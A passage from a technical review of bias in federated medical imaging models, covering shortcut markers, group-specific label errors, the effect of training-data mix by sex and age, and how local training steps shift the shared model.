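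Federated averaging can carry a hospital's signature into the shared model. Take four hospitals of equal size, and suppose that hospital D's X-rays of ill patients all have a small printed symbol, because D sends its sickest patients to one particular machine. Let $m$ be a parameter that raises the disease score whenever the symbol is present. It starts at 0, and D's local training moves it to 1 in every round. The symbol never appears at the other three hospitals, so $m$ has no effect on their loss and their training leaves it unchanged. After the first round the average is 0.25. In the second round D moves $m$ back to 1, the others return 0.25, and the average is 0.44. After $t$ rounds it is

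$$m_t = 1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^t$$

which is 0.68 after four rounds and 0.94 after ten. Averaging slows the shortcut but doesn't stop it, because no other hospital has data that contradict it. If the symbol also appeared on healthy people's scans elsewhere, training there could move $m$ back to 0 each time, and the average would stay at 0.25. Real networks spread such a rule over many parameters, but the logic is the same for a less visible signature, such as unusually high contrast.

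The symbol also harms the shared model indirectly. D's copy can predict its labels without using the lungs, so it learns little about disease, and averaging passes on this weakness.

### The MyThisYourThat experiment

Naumova, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning*, tested how a visual marker in one hospital's images affects a shared model. They split CheXpert at random among four simulated hospitals and trained one model to detect enlarged hearts and another to detect fluid around the lungs. At one hospital, they added a small red emoji to the images of patients with enlarged hearts. For patients there with fluid around the lungs, they substituted X-rays that showed chest drains, which doctors use to remove the fluid.

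The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Tested on | Enlarged heart (emoji) | Fluid (drains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no marks | Unmarked images | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Standalone, no marks | Unmarked images | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Federated, no marks | Unmarked images | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Standalone at the marked hospital | Its own images | 100% | 73.2% |
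| Standalone at the marked hospital | The other hospitals' images | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Federated, one marked hospital | The marked hospital's images | 61.5% | 49.7% |
| Federated, one marked hospital | The other hospitals' images | 55.9% | 50.0% |

A model trained only on the marked hospital's images learned to find the emoji and nothing else. The shared model did not simply adopt this shortcut, or it would have scored close to 100% on those images. Averaging one network that had learned to look for an emoji with three that had learned to look at hearts seems to have produced a network that did neither well. The drains harmed the shared model even more, shifting its focus from the bottom of the lungs, where the fluid collects, to the upper chest, where the drains are. Naumova and colleagues suggest that this happened because drains also appear in the other hospitals' images.

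The drain images did not necessarily show any fluid, so that hospital had wrong labels as well as a visible mark, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Training took only three or four rounds, most with ten epochs of local training, so the hospitals' copies of the model had a long time to drift apart. The same schedule worked when there were no marks, but hospitals that averaged more often might have lost less. Naumova and colleagues did not train a pooled model on the marked images, so it is unknown whether it would have done better. The models date from 2024, and the researchers added the marks themselves, but Rafferty and Rajan's 2025 results show that real collections also contain marks that models learn easily.

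The experiment shows harm to the model, but Naumova and colleagues did not measure performance by sex or age. They also split the data at random, so each hospital should have had a similar mix of patients. Performance at the three unmarked hospitals fell about as much as at the marked one, or more. A gap between women and men could arise if the mark were correlated with sex, for instance if the hospital used the marked machine mainly for women. Federated methods that give each scanner its own normalisation layers can adjust for contrast, but would probably not remove a printed mark.

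### How reliable the labels are

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels a program had extracted from the written reports in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist looked at 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. The two radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was 75% to 85% for "no finding" but 15% to 45% for pneumonia.

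The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so part of the problem is that X-rays are hard to read. But when at least one radiologist rejected a label, the original written report usually supported the rejection (61 of 71 cases for MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 for CheXpert). In one example, the program recorded pneumonia even though the report said there was no sign of it.

An earlier test of the same program gave a much better result. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared the program's labels with radiologists' own reading of the reports, and 90% to 93% were correct. Both results can be true, because a program can be right for most patients even if many of its positive labels are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a program labels 45 of them correctly but also labels 45 healthy patients as having it. It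 is right for 95% of patients, yet half of its pneumonia labels are wrong. Rafferty and Rajan chose their images by label, so they mostly checked positive labels, where such errors are common. Their sample is also small.

The 2024 study also found that three of the four programs it tested had their highest error rates on patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4, did worst on patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Older patients' reports probably mention more findings, which gives a program more chances to make mistakes. Hospitals that use the same program can therefore still end up with labels of unequal quality if their patients differ in age. CheXpert has a much larger share of patients over 80 than the NIH collection, so it would have more of these errors even if the same program had labelled both.

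Counting uncertain findings as absent, as Pandl and colleagues did, labels some ill patients as healthy. For example, some patients whose reports say "possible pneumonia" do have it, but the model learns from their scans as examples without pneumonia. If radiologists are unsure more often about one group, such as frail patients whose bedside X-rays are hard to read, more of that group's ill patients are labelled healthy. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this by leaving out images whose label for the disease was uncertain.

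Underdiagnosis, or calling an ill patient healthy, can deprive people of treatment they need. In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that models underdiagnosed women more often than men, and also underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients more often. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found similar gaps in a newer model tested on 48 findings in PadChest. Underdiagnosis rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 findings. Such gaps can come from the labels, the images or the model's decision threshold, so researchers who want to study the effect of label errors add those errors on purpose.

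### Random errors and errors in one group

It matters whose labels are wrong. Suppose, for example, that hospitals A and B each have 1,000 ill women and 1,000 ill men. Doctors at hospital A miss the disease in 40% of the ill women, who then enter the training data as healthy. As a result, 400 of the 4,000 ill patients, or 10%, have wrong labels.

Suppose 60% of patients with a particular kind of borderline scan are ill, whatever their sex or hospital. A well-trained model's score for such a scan is the share of these patients with a positive label, and the hospitals flag anyone who scores at least 0.5. The score then depends on what else the model can tell from the scan.

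| What the model recognises | Women at A | Men at A | Women at B | Men at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sex nor hospital | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hospital only | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sex only | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sex and hospital | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the 400 wrong labels were spread at random over all ill patients, every score would be 0.54 and the hospitals would flag everyone with this scan. When the errors are all in women at Hospital A, a model that recognises sex but not hospital misses ill women at both hospitals, so A's mistakes harm women who have never been there. If the model also recognises the hospital, only women at A are harmed.

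Jones and colleagues express the same idea in a formula. For a scan $x$, a label $y$ and patient groups $a$,

$$P_{tr}(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P_{tr}(y \mid x, a)\, P_{tr}(a \mid x)$$

where $P_{tr}$ stands for probabilities in the training data. The model's prediction is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each. If the scan reveals the group, one weight is 1 and the model reproduces the errors in that group's labels. If the scan reveals nothing, the weights are the same for every patient with that scan, and all groups share the damage equally.

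As in the earlier example with shifted scores, the AUROC gap does not reveal this kind of bias. In the "sex only" row, the wrong labels multiply every woman's score by 0.8, which lowers women's sensitivity but leaves the order of their scores unchanged. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern for race, though label errors are only one possible cause. Their 117 chest X-ray models had no significant AUROC gap within either hospital, but 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other had a significant gap in false alarms.

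Testing can also hide the bias. If hospital A checks the model against its own labels, women whose disease its doctors missed count as healthy, so the model appears to be right when it misses their disease too.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In 2023, Jones and colleagues tested their theory by relabelling 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Depending on the dataset, the group was women, patients aged 60 and over, non-White patients or patients with darker skin. For each of the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all twenty on the original labels.

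When the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9, wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUROC rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where men lost accuracy as well. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model had learned separate rules for women and men, which left fewer examples for each rule.

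In this comparison, all the combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays and all those below it used images of skin or retinas, so the results could reflect differences between the datasets as well as differences in separability.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using a single dataset of mammograms from four hospitals. Their models classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. In one group of images at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. Some groups were defined by the machine's manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Others were random thirds of the data, which a model could not tell apart (AUROC 0.50).

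The threshold allowed 10% false positives on a separate validation set. The table shows sensitivity for the mislabelled group, measured against the original labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | All labels correct | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
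| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When the validation labels were correct, label errors in a random third of the training images did almost no harm. The same kind of error in the Fujifilm images cut the model's sensitivity for those images by 17 points but barely changed it for the other two manufacturers' images. The model had learned to give dense Fujifilm images lower scores, while the threshold still suited the Hologic images that made up most of the data.

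When the Hologic labels were wrong, scores fell for all three manufacturers. Choosing the threshold on correct labels compensated for the drop, but using wrong labels made the problem much worse. When the model correctly identified a dense breast that was labelled "not dense", the result counted as a false positive, so the procedure raised the threshold until the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic images.

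This matters for federated learning because a hospital often has its own type of scanner. If a small hospital has an unusual scanner and poor labels, its errors would probably stay with its own patients, as they did for Fujifilm. Any group overrepresented among those patients would then be worse off. A hospital that sets its threshold using its own faulty labels would risk repeating the Hologic result.

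### What is missing for federated imaging

None of this evidence on labels comes from federated learning. Jones and colleagues and Stanley and colleagues trained their models on data held in one place. Rafferty and Rajan did not compare label errors between patient groups. The 2024 test of labelling programs made that comparison but did not train diagnostic models on the results. Naumova and colleagues used federated training but did not measure results by demographic group. In 2025, Li and colleagues described research on demographic differences between institutions in federated medical imaging as relatively limited.

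A direct test would mislabel one group, such as ill women, at one simulated hospital. It would then train a federated model and a pooled model on the same data and compare sensitivity for women and men at every hospital. A label-flip experiment, covered below under tracing the gap to individual hospitals, is a partial version of this test.

It is hard to predict whether the gap would be larger or smaller under federated training than under pooled training. Averaging could weaken the rule that gives women's scans lower scores, because the other hospitals' data contradict it. But during long local training, the faulty hospital's copy of the model learns only from that hospital's labels, and each round of averaging would add some of what it learned to the shared model.

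## How the mix of patients in the training data affects each group

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as in their scanners and labels. One may treat mostly men, another mostly old people. To judge the effect of splitting such patients between hospitals, we first need to know how a group's share of the training data affects the model's performance for that group when all the data are in one place. In experiments with pooled training, models worked worse for groups that were rare in the training data, but only for some groups and some kinds of image.

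### The sex-ratio experiment of 2020

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that many later studies build on. The researchers trained chest X-ray models on sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and tested each model on women and men separately. The women's and men's images contained the same number of cases of each disease, so different disease rates could not explain the results. The main experiment covered 14 diseases in the NIH collection, with 20 random splits of the data. The researchers got similar results on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

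Models trained only on images of one sex had a lower AUROC for the other, whichever sex they were trained on. When a sex supplied only 25% of the images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But each sex's AUROC was about the same with a balanced set as with a set made up entirely of that sex. Changes in a group's share of the images therefore matter most when that share is small.

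Larrazabal and colleagues present the changes in charts and significance tests, and a later study of COVID-19 X-rays described the loss Larrazabal's team found as not large. The 20 splits reuse the same patients, so a test that treats the splits as independent probably makes small differences look more certain than they are. These networks date from 2020, and newer work on chest X-rays has mostly found weaker effects of the sex ratio.

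### Sex ratios that made little difference

In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) trained models on data with 11 sex ratios, from no men to only men in steps of 10 percentage points. Each training run used 700 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 700 of other people. The model had to distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs, other pneumonia, or a mixture of the two. Mean accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% in all 33 combinations of sex ratio and task, with no trend across the ratios, and the researchers concluded that sex did not bias the system.

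This is weak evidence, partly because they report accuracy for the whole test set rather than for each sex, so a gain for men could hide a loss for women. Also, the COVID-19 images came from a Spanish hospital group, and all the others came from the NIH collection. Rafferty and Rajan showed that a network can tell X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, and a model that had learned to recognise the hospital would score well for both sexes at any ratio of men to women in the training data.

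### A balanced set with an unequal result

Training on equal shares of each group does not guarantee equal performance either. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) used brain scans from 432 people, 126 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They randomly dropped people until women and men matched in number, age and diagnosis, and trained 50 networks, five on each of ten random splits.

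| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |

Choosing a different threshold for each sex would not make performance equal for men and women, because for every threshold for men, some threshold for women gave both higher sensitivity and higher specificity. The women were not sicker either, since the sexes did not differ on two of three clinical scales, and where the third showed a difference, the men had more severe disease.

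Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that men may tolerate more brain damage before they show symptoms. Healthy men's scans would then look more like those of patients, making the two groups harder to tell apart. Men may also have dementia with a vascular cause more often. The study cannot test either idea, and it is small. Each test set contained 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, about nine of each sex, and the 50 models share patients, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The researchers also could not test other sex ratios, because accuracy dropped sharply when they halved the training set.

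### Skin lesions

Skin images give the clearest recent example of a performance gap between the sexes that changes with the mix of patients in the training data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew seven training sets of 4,412 images each from the ISIC archive, an international collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions. The share of women in each set was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and a similar age balance for each sex. They tested every model on the same kind of balanced test set and repeated the experiment with five random selections.

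The standard model did better for men whenever men were the majority of the training set. It did about equally well for both sexes when the set was balanced, and even when men made up only 25% or 5% of it. It did better for women only when the set contained no men, and that gap was smaller than the gap in men's favor when it contained no women.

Results for each sex were best when the training set contained only that sex, whereas in the X-ray experiment of Larrazabal and colleagues a balanced set worked equally well. So for skin lesions, adding an image of a man to the training data seems to improve results for women less than adding an image of a woman. Raumanns and colleagues did not run significance tests because they had only five runs for each mix. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024) did run them in an earlier version with five mixes, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*,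 and found no significant difference between the sexes in the balanced set.

The pattern also depends on the test images. On magnified images from another collection and on smartphone photographs from Brazil, the models did worse overall and the sex gaps followed the training mix less closely. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with those of Sies and colleagues (2022), who studied a commercially approved skin cancer network. That network was also trained mostly on data from men but showed no significant sex gap. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the amount of data, since the network had learned from more than 150,000 images, and a minority group in a set that large can still have more images than the majority group in a set of 4,412.

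### A group's own data and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separate the effect of a group's own data from the effect of the total. They model the loss for group $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \frac{A_g}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{B_g}{n^{q_g}} + C_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The first term shrinks only with more data from the group itself. The second shrinks with more data from anyone. The last, $C_g$, is a floor that no amount of data removes. The exponents $p_g$ and $q_g$ determine how quickly each benefit fades. If $B_g$ is zero, other people's data do not help the group at all, and if $A_g$ is zero, it does not matter whose data the model learns from.

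Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets, including skin lesions from the ISIC archive, with loss measured as one minus AUROC. In the ISIC data, both terms mattered for patients under 55, but $B_g$ was practically zero for patients aged 55 and over. So images of older patients improved the model's performance on younger patients, with hardly any benefit in the other direction.

With the fitted values and a set of 4,092 images, the formula predicts that increasing the share of older patients from 10% to 50% raises their AUROC from about 0.89 to 0.92. The same increase in the share of younger patients raises their AUROC by less than 0.01. Even when 90% of the images come from older patients, the predicted AUROC is 0.93 for them and 0.94 for younger patients. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the fitted values too literally, because very different values can fit the same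 data. The models are also from 2021. But the idea that the two groups benefit unequally from each other's data fits the asymmetry between women and men that Raumanns and colleagues reported in 2026.

Small shares do the most harm because $1/n_g^{p_g}$ falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a group's first few hundred images help far more than the same number added later. In the skin data, the overall loss rose sharply once older patients made up less than 20% of the training set. Between the extremes, overall performance barely changed, but performance for individual groups could still shift considerably.

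A training set with the same mix as the population is therefore usually not the best, even for average performance. Suppose two groups differ only in size and the smaller one has 20% of the patients. If $p_g = 1$ for both groups, the average loss is lowest when the smaller group makes up a third of the training data. If $p_g = 0.2$, the fitted value for older skin patients, the best share is 24%.

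### Which groups depend on their share

Rolf and colleagues have to train many models to learn how much performance on a group depends on its share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict this dependence. They were responding to conflicting results, including experiments by Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025) in which a model's performance on women's images stayed the same or fell as women's share of the training data rose.

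Their explanation concerns the model's latent representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final scoring step. If women and men with the same diagnosis have similar lists, the final step can apply what it learned from men to women, and the share of women in the training data hardly matters. If the lists differ, the model needs examples of both women and men. Latent separation is how much the lists differ. It is not the same as subgroup separability, because a network trained to identify a person's sex can do so from a chest X-ray, while a network trained to find disease largely ignores the difference between the sexes.

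Alloula and colleagues illustrate the idea by training a network to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into even and odd. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the network still classified green digits well when it had seen hardly any in training. Digits below 5 look different from those 5 and above in ways that do matter to the task, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when its share of the training data fell. All four groups were equally common in the first round of training and equally easy to classify at the start, so initial differences in frequency or difficulty can't explain the contrast.

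The medical tests used MIMIC-CXR, where the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. For each dataset, the researchers first trained a network on a random sample, then continued training it on sets of fixed size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated this nine times for every attribute and fitted a line to the results. The table shows the average rise in a group's AUROC as its share goes from 0% to 100%, when the whole network continues training.

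| Attribute | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Age (split at 60 for X-rays, 50 for skin) | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| White or non-White | 0.001 | not tested |
| Frontal or side view | 0.012 | not applicable |
| Portable or fixed machine | 0.016 | not applicable |
| Source collection | not applicable | 0.077 |
| Random halves | 0.000 | −0.002 |

In chest X-rays, changing the mix of patients by sex, age or race has an effect close to that of changing the mix of randomly assigned groups. The mix of imaging machines has a larger effect, as do all the attributes studied in skin images. Within each dataset, the effect is larger for attributes whose groups are more separated in the model's latent space.

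Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of their claim. Suppose the network is frozen except for its final layer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between two groups' representations among people with the same diagnosis. This distance runs from 0, when the final layer cannot tell the groups apart, to 1, when they never overlap. If two versions of the final layer come from training sets with different mixes, then for each group $a$

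$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where Acc is accuracy. The reasoning is easiest to follow for sensitivity. Each version of the final layer flags certain representations, and the share of ill women it flags can differ from the share of all ill patients it flags by at most $\varepsilon$. That holds for both versions, which gives $2\varepsilon$, and the last term allows for a change in overall performance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall sensitivity stays the same, no change in the mix can move women's sensitivity by more than 4 points. The bound works in one direction only, since a large $\varepsilon$ permits a group to depend on its share but does not force it to.

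The correlation between separation and dependence held in further tests, including training from scratch, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93. It also held for two large chest X-ray models, each pretrained on over a million images. Balancing the additional training data by sex or race had little effect on these models, while balancing by view or type of machine raised the average group's accuracy by two to three points. The evidence that separation causes the dependence is weaker. When the researchers trained a network to reduce separation by about 13%, the slope of the accuracy line fell to 0.00, but it had been only 0.01 before.

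These results contradict the 2020 results less than the table suggests. In the main tests, the first round of training included both sexes, so even models later trained on a set with 0% women had already seen women. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch or retrained the whole network, the effects were up to ten times larger than when they retrained only the final layer. They also tested only one X-ray finding, while Larrazabal and colleagues tested 14. The sex ratio seems to have a small effect on chest X-ray models that have seen a reasonable number of both sexes, and leaving one sex out entirely seems to do more harm.

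### "Under-represented, therefore worse served"

Researchers often attribute a gap in model performance between groups to one group's small share of the training data. This explanation requires three things to be true, and any of them can be false: the group has too few training examples, examples from other people cannot make up for the shortage, and the shortage causes the gap.

A group that makes up a small share of the training data can still have many images, as with the network trained on 150,000 skin images. A group's total number of images can also mislead, because a model needs examples of ill people in particular. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Alloula and colleagues used, patients over 60 supplied 56% of the images. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 28% of their images and 16% of the younger patients' images. Of every 1,000 images, about 157 therefore showed an older patient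 with the condition and about 70 showed a younger one.

Whether images from other patients can substitute for a group's own depends on the group and the task. Across the 22 groups that Alloula and colleagues formed in MIMIC-CXR, a group's share of the data in the first round of training had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much it gained from additional data of its own, and the correlation was also near zero in the skin-lesion data. Low starting accuracy predicted the gain better in MIMIC-CXR (correlation 0.52), but not in the skin-lesion data (0.06). Collecting more data from the worst-served group therefore helps sometimes, but not reliably.

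Klingenberg and colleagues found a gap between groups in brain scans even though no group was underrepresented in the training data. Lotfinia and colleagues provide a similar example for race. They pretrained some networks on 5,576 chest X-rays from each of five race categories, and others on the original, unbalanced collection. Within hospitals, the typical gap in false-alarm rates between race groups was 9.6 points with the balanced data and 8.9 with the unbalanced data. A network with random, untrained parameters had a gap of 9.3. However, they balanced only the pretraining data and still used unbalanced data to train the final scoring step, which turns the network's representation into a diagnosis, so the experiment does not rule out that balancing all the data would help.

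Rafferty and Rajan (2025), by contrast, attribute gaps in performance by age and sex to the make-up of the training data. They tested a chest X-ray model on CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest. It worked best for patients aged 40 to 64, with AUROCs of 0.883, 0.938 and 0.966 respectively, and worse for younger and older patients, whom they describe as under-represented. It also worked better for men in all three collections, most clearly in CheXpert. But they did not vary each group's share of the training data, so the gaps could have other causes. The result for sex also conflicts with that of Lotfinia and colleagues, who found few significant AUROC gaps between the sexes, most of them favouring women.

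### Older patients

Underrepresentation explains age bias least well, because older patients are often numerous. People aged 60 and over account for 24% of the images in the NIH collection, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), but older patients are the majority in MIMIC-CXR. Yet Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age gaps in AUROC in more than half of their models, even within hospitals.

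To test the effect of age directly, Raumanns and colleagues made three training sets of skin lesions: one weighted towards younger patients, one balanced by age, and one weighted towards older patients. Each set had equal numbers of women and men. The set weighted towards older patients was much smaller than the others. The counts for each age group can be calculated from the sizes and proportions they report.

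| Training set | All images | Aged 50 or under | Aged over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards the young | 4,740 | 1,659 | 237 |
| Balanced | 4,120 | 824 | 824 |
| Weighted towards the old | 2,348 | 117 | 822 |

With all three sets, the AUROC was highest for people aged 50 or under and lowest for those over 80. In the last set, the model did better for a group with 117 images than for one with 822, so a shortage of images cannot explain the difference. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, pigment changes and visible blood vessels make lesions on older skin harder to judge.

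However, the experiment does not show that additional images of older people would be useless, because the set weighted towards the old contained no more images of people over 80 than the balanced one. Their share rose from 20% to 35% only because there were fewer images of everyone else. People aged 71 to 80 did benefit from the change from the young-weighted set to the balanced one, which raised their number from about 474 to 824. This agrees with the fitted formula of Rolf and colleagues, in which older dermatology patients benefit from more data on their own group but start from a worse position.

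The COVID-19 experiment had a related problem, in that its training sets differed in size. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate models on six age bands and found that accuracy was best for patients close in age to those in the training set, a more consistent effect than that of sex. The model trained on people over 80 was the least accurate of the six even when tested on its own age group. Its accuracy in telling COVID-19 from healthy lungs was 94.3%, against 98.8% for the model trained on people in their sixties. But it was trained on only 105 images of each kind, compared with 1,496 for the other model.

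For chest X-ray models trained on enough data, the share of older patients seems to matter less. Going from no patients over 60 to only patients over 60 changed a group's AUROC by 0.003 in Alloula and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test. If these models perform worse for older patients, a shortage of their images is probably not the main reason. More likely causes are labels with more errors for older patients, or chests with several abnormalities at once. However, Alloula and colleagues caution that a model may be insensitive to a coarse grouping and still depend on finer ones, so this result may not hold for the much smaller group of patients over 80.

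## Imbalance in the whole network and imbalance between hospitals

Experiments with pooled training vary a group's share of a single dataset. In a federated network, a group's share of the combined data and its share at each hospital can vary independently. Network-wide imbalance means that one group outnumbers another in the combined data. For example, two hospitals that each have 30% women have only this kind of imbalance. Between-hospital imbalance means that a group's share differs from one hospital to the next. A maternity hospital and a veterans' hospital of equal size differ in this way, but their combined data could still be balanced.

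Research on unequal numbers of cases per disease makes the same distinction. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls imbalance in the whole network global imbalance and differences between hospitals mismatch imbalance. *An Experimental Study of Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) measures the two separately, using the cosine similarity between each hospital's counts and the network's counts to measure differences between hospitals. Applied to sex in a balanced network of two equal-sized hospitals, this measure is 1 when each hospital is half women, 0.89 when one is 75% women and the other 25%, and 0.71 when one has only women and the other only men. The measure of network-wide imbalance is zero in all three cases.

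In their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, both kinds of imbalance made the shared model worse, and differences between participants also slowed training. The imbalance in these tests was in the classes that the model had to predict. In the most extreme setting, each participant had images of only one class, so its copy of the model could lower its loss by giving the same answer every time. A hospital that treats only women still has ill and healthy women to learn from, so separating patients by sex should do less harm than separating them by diagnosis.

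### One local step

The split between hospitals provably has no effect if each hospital takes a single step using all its scans, because averaging then equals pooled training. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient over women's scans and $g_m$ the average over men's. With two equal hospitals, one with 75% women and the other with 25%, the averaged gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.75\,g_f + 0.25\,g_m\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.25\,g_f + 0.75\,g_m\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_m$$

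The result is the same whether the split is 50/50 or 100/0. Only the network's overall share of women still matters, so the findings on pooled training apply directly.

With random batches, the equality holds only on average. It also requires that a scan's loss not depend on the other scans in its batch. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales a network's internal values using the average of the current batch. DenseNet-121, the network that Pandl and colleagues trained, uses batch normalisation. A hospital with only women would normalise women's scans against other women's scans, which would not happen in pooled training.

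### Two hospitals and many local steps

When hospitals take many training steps between exchanges, the split of women and men across hospitals can affect the model. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss is $(w-1)^2/2$ for women and $3(w+1)^2/2$ for men. The best value is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the men's loss is three times as steep at the same distance from its minimum. The network has two hospitals of equal size, and half of its scans are of women.

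Pooled training minimises the average of the two losses and arrives at $w = -0.5$. This is closer to the men's best value because moving away from it costs more. In the federated version, each hospital trains until it reaches its own optimum, and the server averages the results. A hospital where women make up a share $p$ of the scans reaches

$$w^*(p) = \frac{4p-3}{3-2p}$$

| Women at the two hospitals | Hospitals' own optima | Shared $w$ | Women's loss | Men's loss | Average loss |
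|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 75% and 25% | 0 and −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Women make up half the network in every row, but the complete split reverses which sex is worse off. At a split of about 87/13, both sexes have a loss of 0.80.

The 75/25 split narrows the gap between the sexes from 0.75 to 0.44, so imbalance between hospitals does not always make a model more biased. The average loss rises by only 0.01, so a researcher who looked only at overall performance would probably miss the change.

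### Why the steeper loss counts for less

In pooled training, each group pulls $w$ towards its own best value in proportion to the steepness of its loss, which gives $(1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1))/4 = -0.5$. A hospital that trains to its own optimum sends the server only the position of the minimum, not how steep the loss is around it. Local training accounts for the difference in steepness if both sexes are at the same hospital, but if they are at different hospitals, the server averages the two optima without accounting for it.

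With fewer local steps, the effect is partial. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, proved that for quadratic losses like these, training with local steps amounts to minimising a different loss, which they call a surrogate. Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, gives a formula for where the shared model settles. For a hospital whose loss has steepness $a$, the pull on the shared model after $K$ local steps of size $\eta$ is proportional to

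$$1 - (1 - \eta a)^K$$

For one step this is $\eta a$, so the pull is proportional to steepness, as in pooled training. As the number of steps grows, it approaches 1 regardless of steepness. The table applies the formula to the 100/0 split with a step size of 0.1.

| Local steps per round | Men's pull relative to women's | Shared $w$ | Women's loss | Men's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.50 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
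| 5 | 2.0 | −0.34 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.20 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.49 |

Men become the worse-off group between the seventh and eighth local steps. Step size also matters. Ten steps of size 0.01 instead of 0.1 would leave $w$ at −0.47, close to the pooled result.

Patel sees a possible benefit in limiting the influence of a hospital with an extremely steep loss. Its data may be poor or unusual, and the shared model could then work better on new cases. But a group's loss can also be steep for good reasons. With the usual loss function for diagnosis, a scan adds the most steepness when the model scores it near 0.5, so a group could lose influence because many of its cases are uncertain.

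Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out how large the shift can get. Let the steepness of the hospitals' losses lie between $\mu$ and $L$, and let $\zeta$ measure how strongly the hospitals disagree at the pooled optimum (the root mean square of their gradients there). If every hospital trains to its own optimum, the shared model ends up at most

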